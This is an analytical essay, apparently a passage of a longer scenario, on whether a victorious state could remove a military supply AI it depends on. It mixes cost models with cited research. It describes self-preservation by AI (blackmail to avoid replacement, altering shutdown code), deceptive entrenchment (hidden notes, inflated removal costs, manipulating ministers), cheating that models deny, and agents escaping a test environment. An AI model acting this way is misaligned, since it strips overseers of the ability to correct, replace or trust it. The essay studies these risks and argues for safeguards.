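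According to Kulveit and colleagues, the process can begin before AI can do the work. If people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and students stop choosing it, so AI is more necessary when it arrives. A ministry that expects to buy a better planning system next year has little reason to open a school for planners this year. Firms that insist on close human oversight also lose business to firms that don't. None of this requires an AI to seek power, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one.

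Governments can become dependent on AI by using it successfully. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) calls this "failure by success". An agency saves money with AI, uses it more widely and cuts the staff who used to do the work, until it no longer has the expertise to take the work back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the argument to armed forces as well as economies. In its account, AI systems begin with emails and administration, then supervise departments, and eventually run supply chains too large for people to manage. Once AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up. At a stage the paper calls "irreversible entanglement", removing AI would risk the collapse of infrastructure and markets, and people would no longer have the skills to take over. An army that gave up AI would be no match for one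 that kept it.

The same paper nevertheless describes AI-enabled weapons, and the careful use of AI in military command, as increasingly essential. It acknowledges where adoption may lead but still doesn't suggest that a state can safely abstain while its rivals adopt. The faction's leaders reasoned similarly.

### How reversible the dependence would be

The word "irreversible" is stronger than the argument supports. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which nobody could shut off without immense losses, but a desperate or patient government might accept those losses.

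*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is more cautious. It examines whether governments will still be able to restrain the development of advanced AI if they later decide they must, listing 15 developments that could get in their way and rating how hard each would be to reverse. It rates five as "almost impossible", including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and six as "difficult", including societal dependence. Barnett based these ratings on his own judgement, not on measurements.

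Barnett's concern about dependence is mainly political. As the economy, the army and daily life rely more on AI, the immediate losses from restraint become easier to see than the dangers it would prevent. He suggests reducing those losses by letting people keep using existing systems while governments stop the development of more dangerous ones. This would not help the victor, because it fears the model it already has.

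He also points out that nobody knows how to prove that a model is gone. The numbers that make up a leading open model take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A neighbouring state might therefore refuse to believe that the victor had deleted its AI. The victor would then suffer all the losses from removing it and still face a neighbour that had armed itself against the AI.

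Sienicki and Sienicki put more weight on preparation. In their view, handing work to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment, and anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why no way of reversing it would remain. The tested fallbacks and retained expertise that they recommend make an AI system easier to shut down, but a fallback must not share the fault that prompted the shutdown. A spare copy of the same AI would keep deliveries running, but people would then have to shut down that copy too.

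History suggests that losing a skill is difficult to reverse, but not irreversible. The United States made Fogbank again and Britain relearned how to build submarines, though both took years. But nothing in those programmes was trying to stop the recovery. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people might be unable to undo very wide delegation to AI, both because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI systems could stop them from trying.

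### How a misaligned AI could deepen the dependence

Christiano's second reason rests on an argument about training that he made in 2019. Developers train an AI by trying enormous numbers of variations and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because doing good work is an effective way to gain influence. He did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it "very plausible" that it would do so by default. Screening could make matters worse, because if developers promote the systems that seem most straightforward, a system that seeks influence does best by seeming straightforward.

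Early on, such a system would mostly try to be useful and look harmless. In the supply office, it could offer to take over the tanker schedule and then the drivers' rosters. It could keep its corrections for faulty fuel gauges in its own working notes, where no planner would look. When ministers asked what removing the AI would cost, it could give a high figure. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that future systems might also manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

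The lock-in condition from the start of the scenario helps distinguish these tactics. Suppose a replacement would be better than the AI by 10 and the switching cost is 8, so the victor should switch. If the AI leaves its methods undocumented and this raises the switching cost to 11, the victor keeps the AI. If the AI instead persuades ministers that the replacement is worth 3 less than it is, the gain appears to be only 7, and the victor again keeps the AI. Ministers can correct the bad advice by getting a second opinion, but the missing documentation still adds 3 to the switching cost after they discover what the AI did.

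An AI can also become entrenched in this way without planning anything. Suppose a ministry tries ten AI tools, and five of them happen to keep poor records, which makes them harder to remove. Each time the ministry's budget shrinks, it drops the tools that are easiest to remove. After a few rounds, most of the remaining tools are ones with poor records, although none of them tried to stay. A tool's entrenchment alone therefore doesn't show whether it has aims of its own.

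Honest work can look the same as a deliberate effort to become hard to remove. A conscientious planner can also take on extra tasks, fall behind on paperwork and warn that a reorganisation will be expensive. The officials Max Weber described kept knowledge to themselves for reasons ranging from ambition to habit.

### Evidence about self-preservation, biased advice and loyal users

To entrench itself, a misaligned AI would have to act to avoid replacement. Several experiments have tested whether AI models do this. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair, and the two worst did so in 96% of runs.

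The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and had put the compromising emails where it would read them. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. That could mean tests understate the danger, or that a model's statements about what is real do not reliably indicate why it acts. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

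In another set of tests in 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models altered the shutdown program and kept working. Two researchers at Google DeepMind found that OpenAI's model o3 stopped altering the program when the instructions said plainly that the shutdown took priority, which suggests that it had been trying to finish its task. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

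These tests involve crude acts over a short period, while entrenchment would take months and look like good work. A more realistic test would give an AI a long simulated job in a supply office and, in half the runs, tell it that it will be replaced. Researchers could compare how well it documented its methods, how much extra work it asked for and what it advised about the change across the two sets of runs.

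There is more direct evidence that an AI's advice might favour its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it sets for staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the employee standard. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

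A model may favor its own work without acting from self-interest. It may judge the work by the same criteria it used to produce it, and so miss the same faults twice. Whatever the cause, if retrained planners drafted a trial plan and the supply office asked the AI to compare it with the AI's own plan, the AI might choose its own even when the planners' was better. The office should have someone else compare the plans.

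People may also defend an AI that others want to remove. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not restore it.

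The protests delayed the removal by about six months, and OpenAI could easily give in because it still had the model. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o tried to win defenders. Its developers had trained it partly on users' approval, and that alone may have made people not want to lose it. Such attachment would probably matter less in a supply office, where officers have more practical reasons to resist a removal, as Pentagon staff did when they kept building workflows on Claude.

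The experiments show that some models will act to prevent their replacement in artificial settings, Epoch's work shows a bias in judgement, and the protests show loyalty among users. No published case combines all three, and none of this evidence shows an AI deliberately entrenching itself in an institution.

### Why sceptics doubt that dependence will defeat control

Institutions routinely replace useful software. AI developers retire models after a year or two, and their customers move to new ones. The Pentagon removed Claude in a little over seven months, during a war, although many of its users liked it. Economists who doubt that harmful lock-in is common would expect this.

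Nearly all these replacements, however, swap one AI model for another, often a newer one from the same company, as in Kim's study. An institution can therefore do without a particular model, but its staff may meanwhile be losing the ability to work without any AI.

Competition between suppliers has a similar limit. A victor that could buy from three developers might give each of them a few provinces, so that no single model could halt all deliveries. This would protect it against one company's demands or one model's faults. But Christiano worried about many automated systems failing together, in a war or after a serious cyberattack, and models trained in similar ways could share a weakness. Suppliers also compete by making AI cheaper and better, which increases the pressure on everyone to use it and makes AI as a whole harder to give up, even though each system is easier to replace.

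People may refuse to let dependence go that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that slide towards disaster without resisting. He says these scenarios include the feedback that worsens dependence but omit the feedback that would check it, such as strikes, protests, new laws and revolt. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

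Jedlička is right that people will respond, but his examples don't settle whether they will succeed. The British government sent troops against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills kept their machines. The farm labourers had more success, since many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. Jedlička accepts that early choices can lock a society in, and that some futures may end in disempowerment. He also predicts a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and income depend on AI and who would defend it. In the victor's army, that bloc could include every commander who relies on the AI's plans to feed their troops.

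People also have to notice a problem before they resist it. Wuttke and colleagues tested this in a British survey, using descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government, even though they lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that stressed officials' inability to understand, reverse or challenge the AI's work sharply lowered both. The survey measured reactions to short texts, not political action. Still, it suggests that people will oppose the dependence only if someone explains it to them. After a war, few people outside the supply office would know about it.

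Sienicki and Sienicki consider a related objection, that institutions will adapt to AI as they did to aviation and nuclear power. They agree that institutions can learn, but reply that safeguards can improve every year and still fall further behind the capabilities of AI systems. For the victor, timing matters more than long-term improvement, because a planning school that opens in five years won't help feed an army this winter.

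The most important objection is that an institution can be locked in to an AI system and still control it. Cities depend completely on electricity, but the grid does not control them. An institution that can't remove its AI may still be able to give it orders, check some of its work and change its instructions. Stix and colleagues reserve their strictest category of loss of control for extreme and permanent harm, such as human extinction, which is far worse than being stuck with an expensive supplier.

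If an AI system is trustworthy, an institution locked into using it loses only money and flexibility. But unlike the electrical grid, an AI may have aims. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Lock-in can keep an institution in that state even after it has seen the danger. In Christiano's description of how this might end, military leaders issue an order, the automated system ignores it, and they have to go through the same system to respond.

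Even a victor that can't yet remove its AI can make this less likely. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires. The AI needs stock figures and road reports to plan fuel deliveries, but it doesn't need the payroll passwords or a direct line to field commanders. Taking those away would disrupt the supply office far less than removing the AI, and would leave the leaders a way to give orders without going through it.

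## Whether a victor could afford to remove the AI

Cutting the AI's access to payroll passwords and field commanders would make it less dangerous, but the victor would still have to decide whether to keep it, replace it with another AI or return its work to people. The victor could compare these options by estimating the total cost of each. The numbers in the example below are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them for a real state.

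### What keeping the AI costs

Suppose the victor's territory normally produces output worth 100 a year. Write h for the yearly chance that the AI causes a catastrophe, L for what the catastrophe would cost, and r for the discount rate, the rate at which the victor gives less weight to losses that lie further in the future. The expected loss from keeping the AI for good is

hL ÷ (h + r).

With h = 2%, L = 5,000 and r = 3%, the expected loss in any one year is 2% of 5,000, or 100. A catastrophe this large can happen only once, so each later year's loss counts only if the state has avoided the catastrophe until then. This works like adding 2 percentage points to the discount rate, which makes the total discounted loss 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000, or twenty years of output. If the victor instead faced the same expected loss every year for ever, the total would be 100 ÷ 0.03, or about 3,333.

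At this discount rate, all the state's future output is also worth 3,333, so an L of 5,000 includes some value for the lives that would be lost.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of risk, which economists call a hazard, to study limits on AI companies. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). At 2% a year, the total reaches 0.2 after ten years, which gives a probability of 18%.

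### What returning the work to people costs

Suppose people need four years to take the work back. For simplicity, the table does not discount costs during the changeover.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Recruitment, training and building | 150 |
| Output lost during the changeover | 30 a year for 4 years | 120 |
| Exposure to rivals | 5% a year of losing 3,000, for 4 years | 600 |
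| AI risk until the changeover ends | 2% a year of losing 5,000, for 4 years | 400 |
| Lower output afterwards | 10 a year for good, or 10 ÷ 0.03 | 333 |
| Total | | 1,603 |

Returning to human work costs 397 less than keeping the AI, but this advantage is fragile. If the yearly chance of defeat by a rival were about 8.3% instead of 5%, the total cost of removal would reach 2,000 and removal would no longer save anything. Leaders who care mostly about the next few years would also keep the AI, because at a discount rate of 5%, keeping it costs 1,429 and removing it costs 1,470.

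A 30% loss of output is plausible for a deeply embedded system but much too high for a lightly used one. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers in Italy, which banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, with programmers in France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4% among the programmers in Italy, who still knew how to write code. An earlier study of the same ban found no significant overall effect, but it looked at only four days on either side of the ban's start.

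Sri Lankan farmers depended far more on chemical fertiliser. After the government banned it overnight in April 2021, along with pesticides, rice harvests fell by 32% and tea production by 18%, according to IWMI, a water research institute.

The permanent loss of 10 a year allows for people who never match the AI's speed.

### What swapping it for another AI costs

Suppose the victor can buy a different AI, with a yearly risk of 1%, and install it in six months. Switching costs 190: 60 in money, 5 in lost output, 75 in exposure to rivals and 50 in risk from the old AI. Keeping the new AI indefinitely costs another 1,250 (1% of 5,000, divided by 0.04). The total of 1,440 is lower than the cost of returning to human work.

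If the new AI has the same flaw as the old one, the risk stays at 2% and the total is 2,190, so the victor would have paid for the swap without reducing the risk. It can't know in advance whether the new AI shares the flaw. If it puts the chance above about 22%, returning to human work is cheaper on average than swapping, and above about 75%, even keeping the old AI is cheaper.

AI models differ in how they behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The three Google models differ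 so much that a victor might find a better-behaved AI without changing developer.

How often a model cheats is some evidence of how dangerous it is, but a cheating rate is not a yearly chance of catastrophe, and a model that cheats ten times as often need not be ten times as dangerous. InternetUA also describes research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

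A new AI might also learn to cheat from the old one's records. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see one another's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If the old AI had been faking stock counts, the victor should keep those records away from the new AI, even if auditors had marked every false entry.

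Gan separates the risk of running a model from the risk of moving to a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The example includes only the first risk. If the replacement were more capable than the old AI, and switching it on carried a one-off 3% chance of catastrophe, the cost of the swap would rise by 150 to 1,590, almost as much as the cost of returning to human work.

A successful swap would also weaken the case for ever returning to human work. With the new AI in place, the AI risk during a four-year return would be 200 instead of 400, so the return would cost 1,403, compared with 1,250 for keeping the new AI.

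### Whether the state would survive the changeover

Suppose the state needs output of at least 80 to feed its people and pay its soldiers. An immediate return to human work would cut output to 70, so the victor can't choose it. The swap would cut output to about 90 for six months, which is still enough.

The victor could fill the gap of 10 a year with stocks or loans, which would have to total 40 over the four years. But it can't stockpile four years of electricity, and lenders may refuse a state that has just fought a war.

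Alternatively, the victor could return the work in two stages of four years, each covering half the functions and carrying half the rival risk.

| | All at once | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 150 | 150 |
| Output lost during the changeover | 120 | 120 |
| Exposure to rivals | 600 | 600 |
| AI risk until the changeover ends | 400 | 600 |
| Lower output afterwards | 333 | 333 |
| Total | 1,603 | 1,803 |
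| Output during the changeover | 70 | 85 |

Removing the AI in stages costs 200 more because it keeps half its functions, and still poses half the risk, for another four years. This still costs less than keeping the AI permanently, and the state survives.

It survives by a smaller margin than the table shows, because the table counts the permanent loss of output only from the end of the second stage. If the functions that people have already taken back produce 5 less a year during that stage, the total would be 1,823 and output would fall to exactly 80, so one bad harvest could push output below the limit.

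The saving also depends on the AI becoming less dangerous as it loses functions. If an AI with half its functions is as dangerous as one with all of them, staged removal costs 2,003, slightly more than doing nothing.

Removing something in stages does not help if no adequate substitute will exist at the end. Sri Lanka had planned to raise its use of organic fertiliser by up to 30% over three years, but replaced that plan with the overnight ban. Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* that the country's compost, manure and straw could not have supplied enough nitrogen for the rice crop alone, even with several years of investment.

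The government lifted the ban after seven months, but was so short of foreign currency that it struggled to import fertiliser again. A victor that abandoned a removal could also find that going back takes time, and it would still have the AI after paying for much of the changeover.

The limit on removing an AI can be political as well as physical. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario in which countries pull AI out of critical infrastructure, public services get worse and unrest grows. People who accepted hunger to win a war may not accept it afterwards to remove an AI that, as far as they can see, has done nothing wrong.

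### What victory changes

The end of a war does not by itself return work to people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, allowing for risk. Once an AI is cheaper, the task returns to a person only if something else changes, such as the AI's risk, human skill, the rules or the cost of switching. Winning a war can change several of these factors.

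An army at peace can manage with a daily or weekly plan, which is easier for people to relearn. Each year this cuts from the changeover saves 280: 30 in output, 150 in exposure to rivals and 100 in AI risk. Demobilisation also frees staff. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and a similar release would bring some of the supply office's planners home.

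With the main enemy beaten, the yearly chance of defeat might drop from 5% to 2%. Removal would then cost 1,243.

But victors are often exhausted. Britain did not ration bread during the Second World War but began to in 1946, when it also owed more than twice its yearly output. A state in that condition might struggle to raise the 150 in money, and it could lose less output before reaching its survival limit.

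New enemies may appear quickly too. The Balkan states that defeated the Ottoman Empire signed a peace treaty with it in May 1913 and were fighting one another about a month later. If a former ally raised the yearly chance of defeat to 9%, removal would cost 2,083 and the victor would do better to keep the AI. A faction that won only because of its AI has the most reason to worry about this.

### Who pays, and who supplies the estimates

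Removing the AI can be worthwhile for the coalition as a whole and still leave some members worse off than keeping it. Suppose three partners won the war and share all costs equally, except that the one with the exposed border would bear the whole cost of any invasion. Removal would cost that partner 934, made up of the full 600 for exposure to rivals and a third of all other costs. Keeping the AI would cost it only 667, so that partner would vote against removal.

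The other two partners would each pay 334 to avoid a loss of 667. Together they gain 664 from removal, more than enough to cover the border partner's loss of 268. They could compensate the border partner by stationing their own troops on its frontier or paying a larger share of the bill. But they would have to keep doing this for four years, and the border partner might not trust them to continue.

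Those who depend most on the AI will also know the most about what removing it would involve, and will have good reason to exaggerate the harm it would do. Germany faced this problem in 2022, when it bought about 55% of its gas from Russia and had to consider doing without it. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes how the government sought advice from the energy and chemical companies that had bet on Russian gas. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy.

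Studies paid for by business groups and trade unions predicted that a cutoff of Russian gas would reduce German output by 6% to 12%. Moll, Schularick and other economists had predicted 1% to 3%. Russia then stopped the gas itself, completely by the end of August. Germany bought more gas elsewhere and used about a fifth less overall, and its output fell by 0.4% in the worst quarter. BASF, which had warned that its largest plant might have to shut, soon announced that the plant could run on half its usual gas.

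Moll and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model. If firms cannot replace gas with anything else, a 20% cut in gas reduces output by 20%. If they can replace even a little, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, output falls by only 2.7%. Depots may likewise find workarounds that no one would think of until the AI was gone, such as borrowing fuel from a neighbour or sending half-empty lorries on a fixed timetable.

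Moll and colleagues had taken part in the debate they were judging. Output also isn't the only measure of hardship, and German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since records began in 1950. Germany could replace Russian gas with gas from elsewhere that burned the same way, but a victor can't import the experience its planners have lost. Even so, the victor should not rely on commanders who use the AI to estimate what removing it would do, and should rely even less on the AI's own estimates. It could withdraw the AI from one quiet province for a month and measure what happens.

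### What delay costs

Each year the victor waits adds 100 in AI risk. It also makes removal harder, because the remaining planners forget, retire or die. Removal is only 397 cheaper than keeping the AI, and each extra year of changeover costs 280, so removal becomes the more expensive option if the changeover takes longer than about five years and five months. If each year of waiting adds six months to the changeover, the victor has less than three years to begin.

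A short delay can still be worthwhile, for example if a hostile neighbour would disarm within a year and so cut the yearly chance of defeat from 5% to 3%. Waiting that year before starting a changeover of four and a half years would cost 1,573 in total, slightly less than starting at once. Waiting a second year with no further improvement would raise the total to 1,783.

The victor might also wait to learn more about the AI. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and new information may arrive.

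Suppose the victor thinks the AI is equally likely to be fairly safe, with h = 0.5%, or quite dangerous, with h = 3.5%. Removing it costs 1,603 on average and keeping it costs 1,703, so without more information the victor should remove it. With a perfect test, the victor could keep a safe AI at a cost of 714 and remove a dangerous one at a cost of 1,903, for an average of about 1,309. That would save nearly 295, or almost three years of output, compared with removing the AI without testing it.

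A year's delay costs up to 240, so the victor could justify waiting about a year for such a test, but no such test is available.

Arrow and Fisher's point doesn't always favour waiting, because delay can have irreversible effects too. The victor can store a copy of the AI and switch it on again, but it can't bring back the last planner who knew how to work without it. If the victor waits, it should at least keep people in practice. In simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline, though their model is only loosely tied to evidence. Germany's leaders also waited, and spent April to August 2022 filling the country's gas stores. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany would have got through the winter without that gas, with its stores still about 25% full.

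### Which functions to take back first

A victor that removes the AI in stages should start with the functions where removal reduces risk the most relative to the output lost. The table divides the AI's risk and the lost output of 30 among five functions, again using invented numbers.

| Function | Share of AI risk | Output lost in the changeover | Share of risk removed per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
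| Orders to field commanders | 35% | 3 | 11.7% |
| Payroll | 10% | 2 | 5.0% |
| Electricity grid | 30% | 10 | 3.0% |
| Rationing | 5% | 2 | 2.5% |
| Supply planning | 20% | 13 | 1.5% |

Taking back control of orders, payroll and the grid in the first stage lowers output by 15, half the total loss, and removes 75% of the AI risk. The second stage then carries 100 in AI risk instead of 200, and the total cost of removal is 1,703. Starting with rationing and supply planning would lower output by the same amount but raise the total cost to 1,903.

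The supply office, where the dependence began, therefore comes last. This gives the planners the most time to train, which they need because their skill is the hardest to recover.

Counting stock by hand should move to the top of the ranking, because it costs little and the victor needs its own figures to tell whether the removal is working. Engineers can't learn to run the whole grid by trial and error, so they must run one region without the AI before they take over the rest. Payroll uses drivers' hours from the AI's supply plans, so someone has to start recording those hours separately.

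The shares of risk are also less separate than they appear in the table, because an AI that had lost every role except supply planning could still starve the army.

### If the AI resists or foresees its removal

The example so far assumes that the AI's yearly risk stays at 2% while people take its work away. A misaligned AI might instead become more dangerous once it had less to lose by acting. If the risk doubled to 4% until the changeover ended, the costs would be:

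| Choice | If the AI does not resist | If resistance doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in half a year | 1,440 | 1,490 |
| Return to human work over 4 years | 1,603 | 2,003 |
| Return to human work in two stages | 1,803 | 2,403 |

Keeping the AI costs 2,000, so if the AI resists removal, neither kind of return to human work is better than keeping it. Resistance hardly affects the swap, which takes only six months. The victor then needs to remove the AI quickly because it may resist, but slowly enough to stay within the survival limit. A swap avoids this conflict only if a safer AI exists.

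Present-day AI agents seem unlikely to survive a high-priority effort to shut them down. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concludes that surviving one is well beyond what the agents have shown they can do. But they can cooperate in secret. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been working together beforehand.

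METR's conclusion is also less reassuring for a victor than for a software company. An AI that runs the grid could retaliate by causing a blackout in the hour before engineers reach the servers, even if they then succeeded in shutting it down.

The AI might act before the victor decides whether to remove it. It would know that its users distrust it and will need it less after the war, so the danger could be greatest around victory. A plan to remove the AI would be hard to keep secret, since an AI that runs the payroll would detect the return of forty planners from the front.

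The victor can partly avoid this problem by preparing during the war. Training planners, counting stock by hand and keeping a province off the system are sensible precautions with any important machine, so they don't necessarily signal that a removal is coming. They also shorten the period in which the AI knows about its removal and can still do something about it.

### Where the estimates are weakest

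The victor can use contracts to estimate the money it would spend and trials to estimate the output it would lose. Together these come to 270 of the 1,603. Another 1,000 depends on the chance of an AI catastrophe and the chance of defeat by a rival, and so does the entire cost of keeping the AI. The next table shows how the best choice changes with the AI's yearly risk, assuming that a swap always halves that risk.

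| Yearly AI risk | Keep the AI | Return to human work | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 714 | 1,303 | 537 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 1,403 | 879 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,603 | 1,440 |
| 5% | 3,125 | 2,203 | 2,538 |

If no other AI is available, the victor should keep its current one when the yearly risk is below about 1.2%, and return to human work when the risk is moderately higher. At a yearly risk of 5%, returning to human work is better even than switching to another AI with half the risk.

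The victor can't tell from experience which row it is in. The AI is almost as likely to run for three years without a catastrophe at a yearly risk of 2% (a 94% chance) as at 1% (97%).

Expert judgements of the risk vary far more than the rows of the table do. Gan takes figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests capping each leading company's risk at, for example, 1% a month, or about 11% a year. In the group's worked example, 18 months of AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan describes these figures as judgements, not estimates from data, and they concern developing new models, which may be riskier than running an old one.

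The victor could not settle the matter by asking the AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used may have missed some cheating. A victor that used one AI to judge another could miss cheating too, and it would be relying on the result to choose between options that differ by years of lost output.
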